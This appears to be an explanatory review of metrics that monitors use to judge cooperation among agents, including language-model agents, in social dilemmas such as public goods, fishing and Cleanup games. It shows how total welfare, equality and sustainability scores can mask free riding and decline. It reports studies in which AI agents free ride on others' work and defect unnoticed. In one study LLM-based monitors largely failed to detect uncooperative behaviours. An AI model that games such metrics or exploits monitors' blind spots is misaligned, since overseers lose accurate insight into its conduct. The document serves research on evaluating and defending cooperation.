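# Metrics of cooperative health in multi-agent systems and how they can be gamed

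## What does it mean for cooperation among agents to be intact?

Metrics of cooperative health are numbers that a monitor uses to judge whether a group of agents is still cooperating. The agents may be fishing crews, firms or, in much recent research, computer programs that learn by trial and error or run on language models. The monitor may be a person, an institution or another program. It rarely sees everything the agents do, so it infers the rest from a few summaries, such as how much the group earned, how evenly the earnings were shared and how much of a shared resource remains. The inference can go wrong by accident, or because agents that are paid or judged by a number have a reason to keep it high by whatever means are easiest, a practice known as metric gaming. To recognise either error, the monitor needs a clear idea of what the numbers are supposed to be evidence of.

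### Social dilemmas

Cooperation needs monitoring only where agents have a reason to stop cooperating. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Defection, or free riding, means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing one's share. The standard example of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version used in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

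Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, distinguish two motives for defecting. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one (3 against 2 above), and fear when cooperating alone pays less than defecting along with everyone else (0 against 1). The prisoner's dilemma has both. The stag hunt has only fear, because hunting the stag pays best if enough others join, while hunting a hare pays a smaller, guaranteed amount. The stag hunt is a borderline case, since nobody gains by deserting a hunt that is sure to succeed, but cooperation can still decline. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, had copies of one language model play the stag hunt at successive stages of training in which each team earned a common reward. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their written reasoning, the agents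 cited the safety of the hare more often, but explicit talk of self-interest did not increase. A monitor that looks only for exploiters can therefore miss a decline in cooperation that happens without them.

A public goods game with five agents will serve as the running example. Each agent starts a round with an endowment of 10 and contributes some amount c, from 0 to 10, to a common pool. If C is the total of all five contributions, the agent's payoff is

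10 − c + 0.5C.

Every unit in the pool gives each of the five agents 0.5, or 2.5 in total. The contributor gives up 1 and gets 0.5 back, so contributing a unit always leaves the contributor 0.5 worse off and the group 1.5 better off, whatever the others do.

| Who contributes | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each non-contributor | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five give 10 | 25 | – | 125 |
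| Four give 10, one gives nothing | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| One gives 10, four give nothing | 5 | 15 | 65 |
| Nobody gives | – | 10 | 50 |

Greed and fear are both present, since a lone defector gets 30 instead of 25 and a lone contributor gets 5 instead of 10. A lone defector also has little effect on the total, which drops by only 12% even though a fifth of the group contributes nothing.

Other dilemmas concern what agents take from a shared resource. A fishery or pasture has a stock, the fish or grass now there, and a flow, the new growth, which depends on the stock. An agent keeps everything it harvests, but everyone shares the loss of future growth. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) explains that agents keep harvesting as long as their own share of the damage is smaller than their gain from one more unit,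 and that an agent that understands this cannot prevent the depletion by holding back alone. In the paper's game, learning agents collect apples that regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. If the agents strip a patch bare, it does not regrow until the game resets.

### Why cooperation can hold anyway

If the agents meet only once, self-interest gives them no reason to contribute. Tewolde and colleagues told six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (both since superseded), to maximise their own points in four one-shot dilemmas. All the models except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time.

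Repetition changes the calculation because a player can use its present move to reward or punish earlier ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains. Suppose that after each round of the public goods game another follows with probability δ, and that the agents follow a rule called grim trigger, under which each contributes 10 until anyone fails to, then contributes nothing ever again. An agent that keeps contributing gets 25 per round, for an expected total of 25/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 30 once and 10 in each later round, for an expected total of 30 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is at least as good when δ is 1/4 or more, so five entirely selfish agents can sustain full contribution if they think another round is at least that likely.

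A cooperative equilibrium is a pattern of mutual cooperation that no agent gains by leaving, usually because others would respond to a defection. Tewolde and colleagues prove in general that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, repeated play can sustain that outcome's payoffs, provided another round is likely enough. The threat of that response has to be credible, meaning the agents would want to carry it out when the time came. Here they would, because an agent that contributes after all the others have stopped gets 5 instead of 10.

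The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict it, since universal, unconditional defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. When Tewolde and colleagues had their models play repeatedly with δ at 0.8, average payoffs rose from 0.07 to 0.59 on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. This is a large gain but still well short of what the theory allows. In the public goods game, three of the six models often defected in the first round.

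Grim trigger is also brittle, because a single slip ends contributions permanently. A milder rule is to stop contributing for one round after a defection and then resume. The defector gains 5 in the round it defects and loses 15 in the next, so the rule deters defection once δ reaches 1/3. If someone defects anyway, the group total is 110 in that round, 50 in the next, and 125 again after that. An agent that cooperates with cooperators and withdraws cooperation from defectors is called a reciprocator.

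### Three things a monitor may want to know

Cooperation among agents is intact if it would survive a defection. Someone monitoring the agents may instead want to know whether they are cooperating now or whether outcomes are good now. Most metrics in use measure outcomes.

Suppose two groups play the running example, one made up of reciprocators who follow the one-round rule and the other of agents who always contribute 10. As long as nobody defects, the groups look the same, with everyone contributing 10 and earning 25, for a total of 125. If one agent in each group then gives nothing, the results differ. Among the reciprocators, the defector earns 30, then 10, and would have done better to keep contributing if δ is above 1/3. Among the unconditional contributors, it earns 30 in every round for as long as it likes, and the next agent to defect raises its own payoff from 20 to 25. Tracking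 only the total would make the exploited group look healthier, because its total stays at 110 while the reciprocators' total drops to 50 for a round.

For cooperation to survive a defection, the defector has to lose by defecting, or others will copy it. Contributions also have to resume afterwards. Grim trigger deters defection, but contributions never resume once it is triggered. Unconditional contributors don't deter defection, and they have nothing to recover from because they never stop contributing in response to it.

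Agents can also cooperate for reasons unrelated to how anyone would respond. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes an automated search that optimises agents' programs for the welfare of the whole group. It states that the resulting cooperation comes from joint optimisation and is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. Such a group can score very well, but its scores don't show what would happen if someone replaced one of the programs with a selfish one.

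The Avalon-M1 experiments show the same gap in a trained language model. In a public goods game without punishment, average contributions fell from 81% of the endowment at training step 100 to 31% at step 150, and recovered only to about half by step 200. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. Cooperation under punishment was real and, on this evidence, stable, but anyone monitoring only that version would have missed the collapse in the agents' readiness to contribute without enforcement. In a fishing game with the same model, the agents asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable quota at every stage, the stock never collapsed, and no agent ever used the option of reporting overfishing to an authority. That record is equally consistent with a group that would report a serious offender and one in which nobody would.

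Some researchers try to measure directly how well cooperation survives disruption. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) defines cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist and recover from events that threaten its joint welfare, and to transform in response to them. The paper compares curves of well-being indicators with and without a disruption, separately for the decline and the recovery. A ratio near 1 means that the disruption made little difference. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents in an apple-harvesting game with sudden losses of apples and a bot that overharvested throughout. The two populations had similar levels of equality and obtained apples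 at a similar pace, but the people preserved more apples and trees and were more resilient. Averages over a whole episode are less sensitive to how a group degrades and recovers, according to the study.

Even so, the indicators behind this resilience score (apples, trees, equality and access to food) all measure results. The score shows whether good results survive a disturbance, which is close to showing whether cooperation survives, but not quite the same. In the running example, unconditional contributors with a permanent free rider keep 110 of 125, a ratio of 0.88, for as long as they tolerate the free riding. A group that responds with grim trigger falls to 50, a ratio of 0.40. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) ties the term more closely to conduct by requiring that the group sustain its performance through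 its agents' coordinated behaviour.

### Outcome metrics and process metrics

An outcome metric measures what agents end up with, such as total payoff, equality of payoffs or remaining stock. A process metric measures the acts through which they cooperate, such as contributing, passing on warnings or responding to defection.

How much agents cooperate and how well they do can differ widely. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both for an investment game in which language-model agents choose between private investments and a shared pool with a higher collective return. A group running on Llama-4 put 82.9% of its investments into the pool and finished with an average wealth of 3,873, while a group running on Qwen3.6 put in none and finished with 3,850. Nobody could tell from wealth alone which group had cooperated. The groups differed in both model and instructions, so the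 comparison is not evidence that cooperating was useless. Qwen3.6 agents with the same kind of instructions as the Llama-4 group cooperated 56.8% of the time and reached an average wealth of 5,453.

A team's score on a common task can also hide failures of cooperation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that replacing a team's lead agent changed the team's score significantly, while replacing the specialists around it produced about as many gains as losses. The score was based on the final product, and the lead could often score well using only its own files. False claims about availability and disagreements between the parties' records did not affect the score. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) measures separately whether agents look up a danger that threatens someone else, pass on the warning, and act on warnings they receive, because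 the team's success alone does not show which of these happened.

Process metrics also have limits. A contribution rate shows whether agents are cooperating now, and it was 100% in both of the imagined groups above. Only a record of how agents respond to defection is direct evidence of whether cooperation will survive, and no such record can be made while everyone cooperates.

### Why researchers report several numbers

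When all agents share one reward, the size of that reward is an adequate measure of how the team is doing. When incentives are mixed, Perolat and colleagues argue, no single number can adequately track the state of the group. In their experiment, agents early in training moved at random and harvested well. Then they learned to harvest fast and stripped the apple patches, and their harvest fell to less than half its starting level. Later both the total harvest and its sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because the agents had learned to fight. They could knock one another out of the game for 25 steps, and with fewer of them harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. Judged by those two metrics alone, the group would seem to have learned restraint, but another metric, "peace", which tracked how rarely agents were out of the game, fell steadily during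 the recovery.

Du and colleagues found that nearly all work on mixed incentives reports the group's total return, but that there is little consensus on how else to measure cooperativeness, and many metrics are specific to one task. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), for example, adds a measure of how evenly agents share the labour that a public good requires, because agents can receive equal rewards even when one does all the work.

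Most metrics in use or proposed belong to four families. Welfare indicators add up or average what all the agents receive. Equality indicators measure how evenly they receive it. Sustainability indicators measure whether the rewards, or the resource behind them, last over time. Reciprocity indicators measure how agents respond to what others have done, in particular whether a defector keeps benefiting from everyone else's cooperation.

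## What do total welfare and equality show, and what do they hide?

Welfare and equality need the least data of the four families. A monitor can calculate both from a list of what each agent earned. Most of their limitations arise because that list doesn't record what the agents did.

### The formulas

Most later work takes its definitions from Perolat and colleagues. Let N be the number of agents, T the number of time steps in an episode, and Rᵢ the return of agent i, meaning the sum of its rewards over the episode. Then

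U = (sum of all Rᵢ) / T

E = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × sum of all Rᵢ)

U is the group's earnings per time step, averaged over episodes. The fraction in E is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the sum of the gaps between every two agents' returns, with each gap counted twice, divided by 2N times the group's total return. E is 1 when everyone earns the same. If one agent earns everything, E is 1/N rather than 0, so a group of five cannot score below 0.2 as long as nobody's return is negative.

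Both formulas are still in use. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, applies them to programs that language models write for groups of ten agents. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) computes E for language models that share a resource under unequal power. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes E as standard in research on social dilemmas.

U has no fixed maximum, so a value from one game means nothing in another. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, get round this in their simulation GovSim by dividing by the best the group could have done. In one GovSim scenario, five language-model agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Whatever they leave at the end of a month doubles, up to the limit of 100. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 600 tons over the 12 months of a run. Efficiency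 is

u = 1 − max(0, 600 − total catch) / 600,

which is simply the catch as a share of 600, capped at 1. The scale doesn't start where one might expect, because a group that empties the lake in the first month has still caught 100 tons and scores 16.7%. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds a combined score from GovSim's metrics and gives total gain and equality a weight of one eighth each. Survival time, survival rate and overuse get a quarter each, on the grounds that they assess sustainability directly.

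### Reading the two numbers together

In the running example, one round is one time step, so U is the group total. The table shows both indicators as agents switch from contributing 10 to contributing nothing.

| Contributors | Group total | Share of maximum | Equality (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 110 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 95 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 65 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
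| 0 | 50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With one defector, the defector receives 30 and the other four agents receive 20 each, which makes four gaps of 10. Counting each gap twice gives 80, and 2N times the total payoff is 1,100, so E is 1 − 80/1,100, or about 0.93. As more agents defect, E keeps falling until two contributors remain, then rises to 1 when nobody contributes. Someone monitoring only E would mistake the defection of the last two contributors for a recovery.

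GovSim's results show the same pattern. Groups running on Llama-3-70B destroyed the resource in the first month of every run, yet they scored 90.7% on equality. Groups running on GPT-4o, the best model in the study, scored 94.4%, though their efficiency was more than three times as high, at 55.0%. Both models are long superseded, but newer ones produce similar results. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of GPT-6-Sol shared their returns in a public goods game about as evenly as teams of Claude Opus 5.5, even though the GPT-6-Sol teams earned much less.

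Equality is more informative when most of a group cooperates and someone exploits the others. When Piatti and colleagues put a greedy newcomer into a community of GPT-4o agents, equality fell from 94.4% to 71.7%. But the size of such a fall depends on what the monitor counts as payoff. If each agent in the running example started with 100 instead of 10 and could still contribute at most 10, a lone defector would gain as much as before, but E would be 0.99 instead of 0.93, because the same gap would be smaller relative to everyone's payoff.

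Total welfare is a better guide in this game. Each unit contributed adds 1.5 to it, so the total is always 50 + 1.5C, where C is the sum of contributions. A monitor who knows the rules can work out C exactly from the total, but not who contributed.

In other games, the total doesn't even show how much agents cooperate. In Cleanup, a game studied by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, agents collect apples that grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Gallego notes that the group's reward peaks at some intermediate number of cleaners, so the same low total can mean too few cleaners or too many. Sustainability is low when there are too few, and equality is low when there are too many, because the cleaners do the work while the harvesters get the apples. When Gallego had language models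 revise their programs for the game, adding equality, sustainability and peace to the average reward they were shown led to programs that earned 20% more with one model and 54% more with another.

The total can also be high for reasons unrelated to restraint. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports runs of Harvest, an apple game with fragile regrowth, in which one agent never learned to collect apples. The others had one fewer rival, so the apples lasted and the group's total was very high, much as the randomly moving beginners in Perolat's game harvested well. The researchers dropped such runs from their main results. As an alternative, they multiplied the total by E. In the running example this gives 125 under full cooperation, 102 with a lone defector and 50 when nobody contributes, so it distinguishes full cooperation from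 no contribution, even though E is 1 in both.

Total welfare can also understate how well a group manages a shared resource. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, agents could fine one another, which reduced the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. A single agent that disliked earning less than others could make the harvest sustainable by fining the agents that overharvested, but the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. A monitor needs the number of apples eaten as well as the net return to recognise that the resource was better managed.

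### When payoffs are negative

The Gini formula assumes that no agent's total reward is negative. Fines can push a total below zero, and so can work that lowers the worker's own reward. In Gallego's version of Cleanup, for instance, an agent loses 1 unit of reward each time it uses the cleaning beam.

Suppose four agents in a group earn 5 each and the fifth, which does all the cleaning, ends at −15. The total is 5, and E is 1 − 160/50, or −2.2. If the cleaner ends at −20, the total is zero and E is undefined, because the formula divides by the total. If the cleaner ends at −25, the total is −5, the fraction turns negative, and E is 5.8. As the cleaner's loss grows from 15 to 25, the equality score moves from far below its normal range to far above it.

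These problems arise in practice. The programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for Gallego's Cleanup at the first attempt had an average U of −1.01 and an average E of −3.06, with a low of −15.9. A rival method that improves the model's instructions rather than the program reached a U of 0.77 with an E of −1.75, which Gallego interprets as a sign of free riding. The negative value supports that reading, because when the total is positive, E can be negative only if at least one agent ended below zero. The size of E is harder to interpret, because it depends heavily on how close the total is to zero, and an average over runs with positive and negative totals has no clear meaning.

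*Voluntary Collusion* deals with the problem, in one of its checks, by leaving out games whose total is close to zero. This keeps the arithmetic stable, but a monitor that did the same would discard the episodes in which a group achieved almost nothing. Multiplying the total by E works better here. The total cancels out of the denominator, leaving

(sum of all Rᵢ) − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / 2N,

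which has a value whatever the signs. For the three cases above it gives −11, −20 and −29, a steady decline.

### The same total from fewer contributors

None of this arises in the running example, where payoffs are always positive. But both indicators can still miss a large change in who is cooperating. Suppose all five agents contribute 6, then three cut back to 3 and the other two raise their contributions to 10 to make up for it.

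| | All give 6 | Three give 3, two give 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of contributions | 30 | 29 |
| Payoffs | 19 each | 21.5 for the three, 14.5 for the two |
| Group total | 95 | 93.5 |
| Equality of payoffs | 1 | 0.91 |
| Equality of contributions | 1 | 0.71 |

The total drops by 1.6%, a change that ordinary variation between rounds could easily hide. Equality of payoffs falls to 0.91, about the same as with a lone defector. In the last row, the Gini formula is applied to contributions instead, and the change is three times as large. The gaps between agents are the same in both calculations, since an agent that gives 7 less keeps 7 more. But the average payoff is more than three times the average contribution, so the same gaps are smaller relative to the average payoff.

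*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which carries a 2022 conference date but appeared online in 2026, turns this calculation into a metric called "mutual", or M. It replaces each agent's return with its labour Lᵢ, the number of time steps the agent spends on a designated productive action, such as firing the cleaning beam in Cleanup:

M = 1 − (sum of |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| over all i and j) / (2(N − 1) × sum of all Lᵢ)

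Dividing by N − 1 instead of N makes the scale run from 0, when one agent does all the work, to 1, when all agents work equally. The uneven group in the table then scores 0.64 rather than 0.71.

The paper tested several kinds of learning agents in pairs, in a hard version of Cleanup where half of all cleaning attempts failed. When each agent's reward was the average for the pair, M was 0 in all ten trials, because one agent did the cleaning and the other only collected apples. These pairs put in almost as much labour as pairs trained with the paper's own method, which scored 0.74 on M, but they earned 42% less, a gap that would have been visible in U. Pairs of a third kind of agent, trained to dislike unequal rewards, are a better example of masking. They averaged 0.60 on equality of payoffs and only 0.22 on M, though both figures varied a lot between trials. According to the paper, the free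 rider mostly left some apples for its partner instead of taking up cleaning. A monitor that judged these pairs by their payoffs would have thought them much more cooperative than their division of work showed.

### Work that achieves nothing

Five agents that each contribute a single unit of labour score a perfect 1 on M, so M means little without the total amount of labour. Because Lᵢ counts every use of the cleaning beam, agents could also score 1 on M, and high on total labour, by firing equally often at clean water. The paper also reports reward per unit of labour, which would fall in that case.

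Another remedy is to count results instead of effort. Guo and colleagues record how many tiles of waste each agent clears, then compute an "effective number of cleaners" by dividing 1 by the sum of the agents' squared shares of the total. The score is 5 if five agents clear equal amounts and 1 if one agent clears everything. The uneven contributors in the table would score 3.7.

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, go further and ask whether a teammate used the work. They study Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soups. They identify pairs of actions in which one player creates a condition that the other's action needs, for example by putting an onion on a counter where the other picks it up. Such a pair counts as constructive only if the onion ends up in a finished soup and does not return to the first player in the same state, so passing an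 onion back and forth doesn't count.

Biswas and colleagues paired people with leading AI agents built to work with unfamiliar partners. Earlier work had called these agents cooperative because their teams earned high rewards, but constructive pairs were consistently rare. In many kitchens one player can do the whole job, and a person may compensate for an idle partner.

Teams made up entirely of language models have similar problems. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game for such teams. According to *TandemBench* (2026), its chef and assistant work in separate areas with different ingredients and appliances, so some steps are impossible until the other agent hands something over. *Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 study, ran three families of models in this game and added layouts in which either agent could finish alone. It tracked requests and responses as well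 as whether the dish got made. Teams with high task success often took redundant actions and made requests that the partner answered late or never. Success also depended strongly on which model played which role, and a verifier had to correct some of the agents' actions. Prompting the agents to reason about their partner's knowledge and goals improved some measures but did not reliably remove the failures.

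The two agents in Collab-Overcooked share a goal, so an ignored request is more likely to reflect poor coordination than free riding. The study is therefore evidence that a good result can hide bad teamwork, but it is weaker evidence about agents that have a reason to let others do the work.

### If the total holds, does hidden free riding matter?

One might reply that a monitor should ignore how the work gets done. People want cooperation for its results, and if a group earns as much with two cleaners as with five, the other three can do something more useful. A monitor that required equal labour would penalise specialists.

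In Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup, groups of five agents that disliked earning more than others achieved a large total return with only two of them cleaning consistently. Guo and colleagues studied eight recent language models in a harder Cleanup, where agents also had to discover which tools removed which kind of waste. Each team consisted of five copies of one model and played five trials on the same map. For nearly every model, the effective number of cleaners fell over the trials. But teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept total cleaning high and their returns held up, which suggests specialisation. The Claude agents watched which tools others were using and chose complementary ones. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on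 harvesting." So total welfare did fall when the work went undone, at least by the later trials.

The reply is much weaker as a claim about the future. The two groups in the table have totals of 95 and 93.5. The first would lose 9 if one of its agents giving 6 stopped contributing, and the second would lose 15 if one of its agents giving 10 stopped.

The heavy contributors also have more reason to stop contributing. Suppose the agents follow grim trigger, where any cut in contributions ends cooperation for good. An agent in the even group earns 19 per round if it continues, or 22 once and then 10 per round if it stops. Continuing is at least as good when the chance δ of another round is 1/4 or more, the same threshold as for full contribution. A heavy contributor in the uneven group earns 14.5 per round if it continues, or 19.5 once and then 10 per round if it stops, so δ must be at least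 10/19, or about 0.53. No harsher threat could lower that threshold, because an agent can always secure 10 by contributing nothing. If δ is 0.4, the even group can be in a cooperative equilibrium and the uneven group cannot, even though their total welfare differs by only 1.6%.

Specialisation need not have this effect. If the harvesters shared some of their gains with the cleaners, the cleaners would have as much to lose as anyone else. A monitor should worry when the agents who do most of the work receive low payoffs, which it cannot detect from total welfare or from either equality score alone.

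Guo and colleagues produced this combination by putting five different models in one team. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning, and its share of the work grew over the trials, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, so its welfare looked good. But Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Nobody tested what would happen if Claude stopped cleaning.

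In Cleanup, Claude kept cleaning for all five trials even though it had noticed that others were not helping. In the companion game, cooperation means leaving apples on the trees so that more will grow. Playing with the same four partners, Claude soon concluded that "Apples held back mostly go to others" and stopped leaving them.

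## What do sustainability indicators show, and how can they stay high while a resource runs down?

Total welfare and equality don't depend on when the agents' earnings arrived or on what the agents left behind. Two groups can catch the same amount of fish, one from a lake that is still full and the other from a lake that is now empty. Researchers use sustainability indicators to tell such groups apart. Different indicators measure when rewards arrive, how long the resource lasts, how often agents take too much, or how much of the resource is left.

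### When rewards arrive

Perolat and colleagues' original measure, S, is the average time at which agents collect rewards. For each agent i, tᵢ is the average of the time steps in which its reward was positive. Then

S = (sum of all tᵢ) / N,

averaged over episodes. A group that strips a resource early gets nothing later, so its S is low. In the apple game of Perolat and colleagues this worked as intended. Once the agents had learned to harvest as fast as they could, the apples were gone about halfway through each episode, and S dropped sharply.

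The sustainability measure S, the average step at which an agent harvests, is less reliable in other cases. Over ten steps, an agent that harvests steadily scores 5.5, while an agent that waits and then strips the resource in steps 8 to 10 scores 9. A higher S is therefore not always better, and agents that do all their harvesting at the end score highest.

An agent that takes 90 units at step 1 and one unit at each later step also scores 5.5, because S depends only on whether a reward was positive. This matters little when agents pick apples one at a time, but a lot when they choose how much to take. Weighting each step by the amount taken would lower this agent's score to about 1.5. But the agent that waits would still score 9 if it took equal amounts in the last three steps. An agent that never collects anything has no average time, so someone has to decide how to count it.

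### Survival and over-usage

In GovSim's fishing scenario, agents decide how many tons to catch each month. Piatti and colleagues report both survival time, the last month that begins with more than 5 tons of fish in the lake, and survival rate, the share of runs in which the lake lasts all 12 months. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same runs. Groups running on GPT-4 lasted 3.9 months on average, about a third of the maximum, but only 6.7% lasted the full year. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports "survival" as a percentage of the 12 rounds, so its figures are comparable with GovSim's survival times, not its survival rates.

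Over-usage is the share of actions that exceed the sustainable limit, which for the whole group is half the stock, or 50 tons from a full lake. The published formula compares each agent's catch with this group limit, so five agents could empty the lake by catching 20 tons each and over-usage would be zero. The published scores were probably calculated differently, because several models emptied the lake in the first month with over-usage well above 20%. The published formula could not give a score that high, since only one agent in five can catch more than half of the fish. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* uses a per-capita limit instead, which would be 10 tons each for five agents and a full lake.

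The table applies these indicators to four imaginary groups in the GovSim lake, using the per-capita limit and allowing fractions of a ton. The last column gives the stock after the final harvest and regrowth.

| What the five agents do | S | Survival time | Over-usage | Total catch | Stock left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10 tons every month | 6.5 | 12 | 0% | 600 | 100 |
| Each takes 11% of the stock every month | 6.5 | 12 | 100% | 395 | 28 |
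| Each takes 10 tons for 11 months, then 20 | 6.5 | 12 | 8% | 650 | 0 |
| In month 1, one takes 60 tons and four take 10 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 100 | 0 |

The first three groups have the same S and the same survival time, although one of them has lost 72% of its fish and another has none left. Survival time doesn't reflect a decline until the stock reaches the collapse threshold, and it doesn't capture a collapse that happens at the last harvest. The composite score in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* emphasises survival time, survival rate and low over-usage, and all three groups would get the maximum score on the first two.

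Over-usage detects the slow decline, but it measures how many actions take too much, not how much too much they take. A group in which everyone takes slightly too much scores 100%, while a group that empties the lake in a month scores 20%. The score would still be 20% if one agent took all 100 tons. Comparing tons is more sensible, since the slow decliners exceed the sustainable catch by 10% and the group that empties the lake at once exceeds it by 100%.

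The same distortion appears in GovSim's published results. Groups of Llama-3-8B agents emptied the resource in the first month of every run, with an over-usage of 20.0%. Groups of Claude 3 Opus agents had almost the same over-usage, 21.0%, but lasted 6.9 months on average, and nearly half of them survived the full year. Qwen-110B groups lasted 4.5 months with an over-usage of 47.0%, which is far worse than the over-usage of the Llama-3-8B groups that collapsed immediately. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to communities of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, while over-usage rose only from 10.8% to 15.7%.

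### What a surviving resource shows about the agents

A collapse may result from poor reasoning rather than greed. Piatti and colleagues gave each model separate tests of reasoning about the fishery. In one test, the model had to work out the sustainable catch without being told what the other agents would do, and scores on it explained 82% of the variation in survival time between models. Groups also survived four months longer on average when each agent received a reminder of what would happen if everyone took more than the limit, which the reminder gave as a number.

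Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, confirmed the improvement but attributed most of it to telling agents the sustainable limit rather than to the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They also found that some recent small models, notably a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, could manage the resource sustainably, unlike the small models of 2024. Survival therefore partly measures arithmetic ability. A group may overfish because its members miscalculate, or survive because it was told the limit and didn't have to work it out.

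A resource can also last because fewer agents are using it. In one of Perolat and colleagues' experiments, only one of the twelve agents could knock others out of the game. It learned to keep the others away from part of the map, which let it harvest sustainably there.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, separates the survival of the resource from the survival of the group. In this extension of GovSim, each of five agents needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if they run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently, so the lake has one fewer agent to feed. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. The standard lake had a sustainable catch of 50, more than the 35 the agents needed. When the agents had no power to make laws, 72.5%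 of runs reached the twelfth round with at least one agent still active, but only 52.5% did so without anyone starving. In a harsher version, where the sustainable catch shrank to 28, the figures were 20% and zero.

Even the stricter of these two measures can mislead, because it doesn't count members whom the group expels. Rehm let agents in the harsh version write laws and vote on them, and 2.5% of the groups finished without starvation. Letting the models reason at length raised this to 27.5%, and so did giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start. All eleven groups that succeeded with longer reasoning had expelled members, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with a treasury kept all five members and shared out the reserve.

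A group's survival without defectors also does not show how it would cope with one. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a resource-management simulation in which every group of cooperative language-model agents got perfect scores, surviving all 12 rounds with zero over-usage. The researchers then added agents with uncooperative behaviours drawn from game theory, any of which could make the system collapse within one to seven rounds. Defences based on language models detected some of these behaviours, but others remained largely undetectable.

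The perfect scores in the undisturbed runs did not reveal this fragility. GovSim's greedy newcomer did less damage. A third of the communities still lasted the year, and in one run the original members persuaded the newcomer to take less. The two simulations differ too much to compare directly, but in both, a group's survival is more informative when a known defector is present.

### Measuring the stock itself

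*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) bases its main indicator on the stock. Four copies of one model act as households that produce and use electricity and share an energy reserve. Each household needs 10 kWh at night and has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day, so the four together fall 11 kWh short each round. They can cover the shortfall from the reserve, use less, or contribute some of their surplus. The instructions tell each agent to keep its own supply going and warn that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity, but don't ask it to cooperate. The agents can't communicate.

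The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. It regrows fastest when half full and not at all when empty, so half of capacity is the level that can support the most use. If M is that level and R is the reserve at the end of a round, the "reserve gap" is the average over all rounds of

max(0, M − R) / M.

A gap of zero means the reserve never ended a round below M. A gap of 0.5 could mean that the reserve stayed at half of M throughout, or that it was at M for half the rounds and empty for the rest.

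The study covered 180 runs of 24 rounds with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. When the reserve could replace at least 11 kWh per round, the gap was zero or close to it for all three models. The average gap was between 0.13 and 0.36 when the reserve could replace at most 10 kWh, and between 0.39 and 0.58 when it could replace at most 9.17 kWh. This depletion was avoidable, since a calculated policy that served the whole group kept the gap at zero in every condition.

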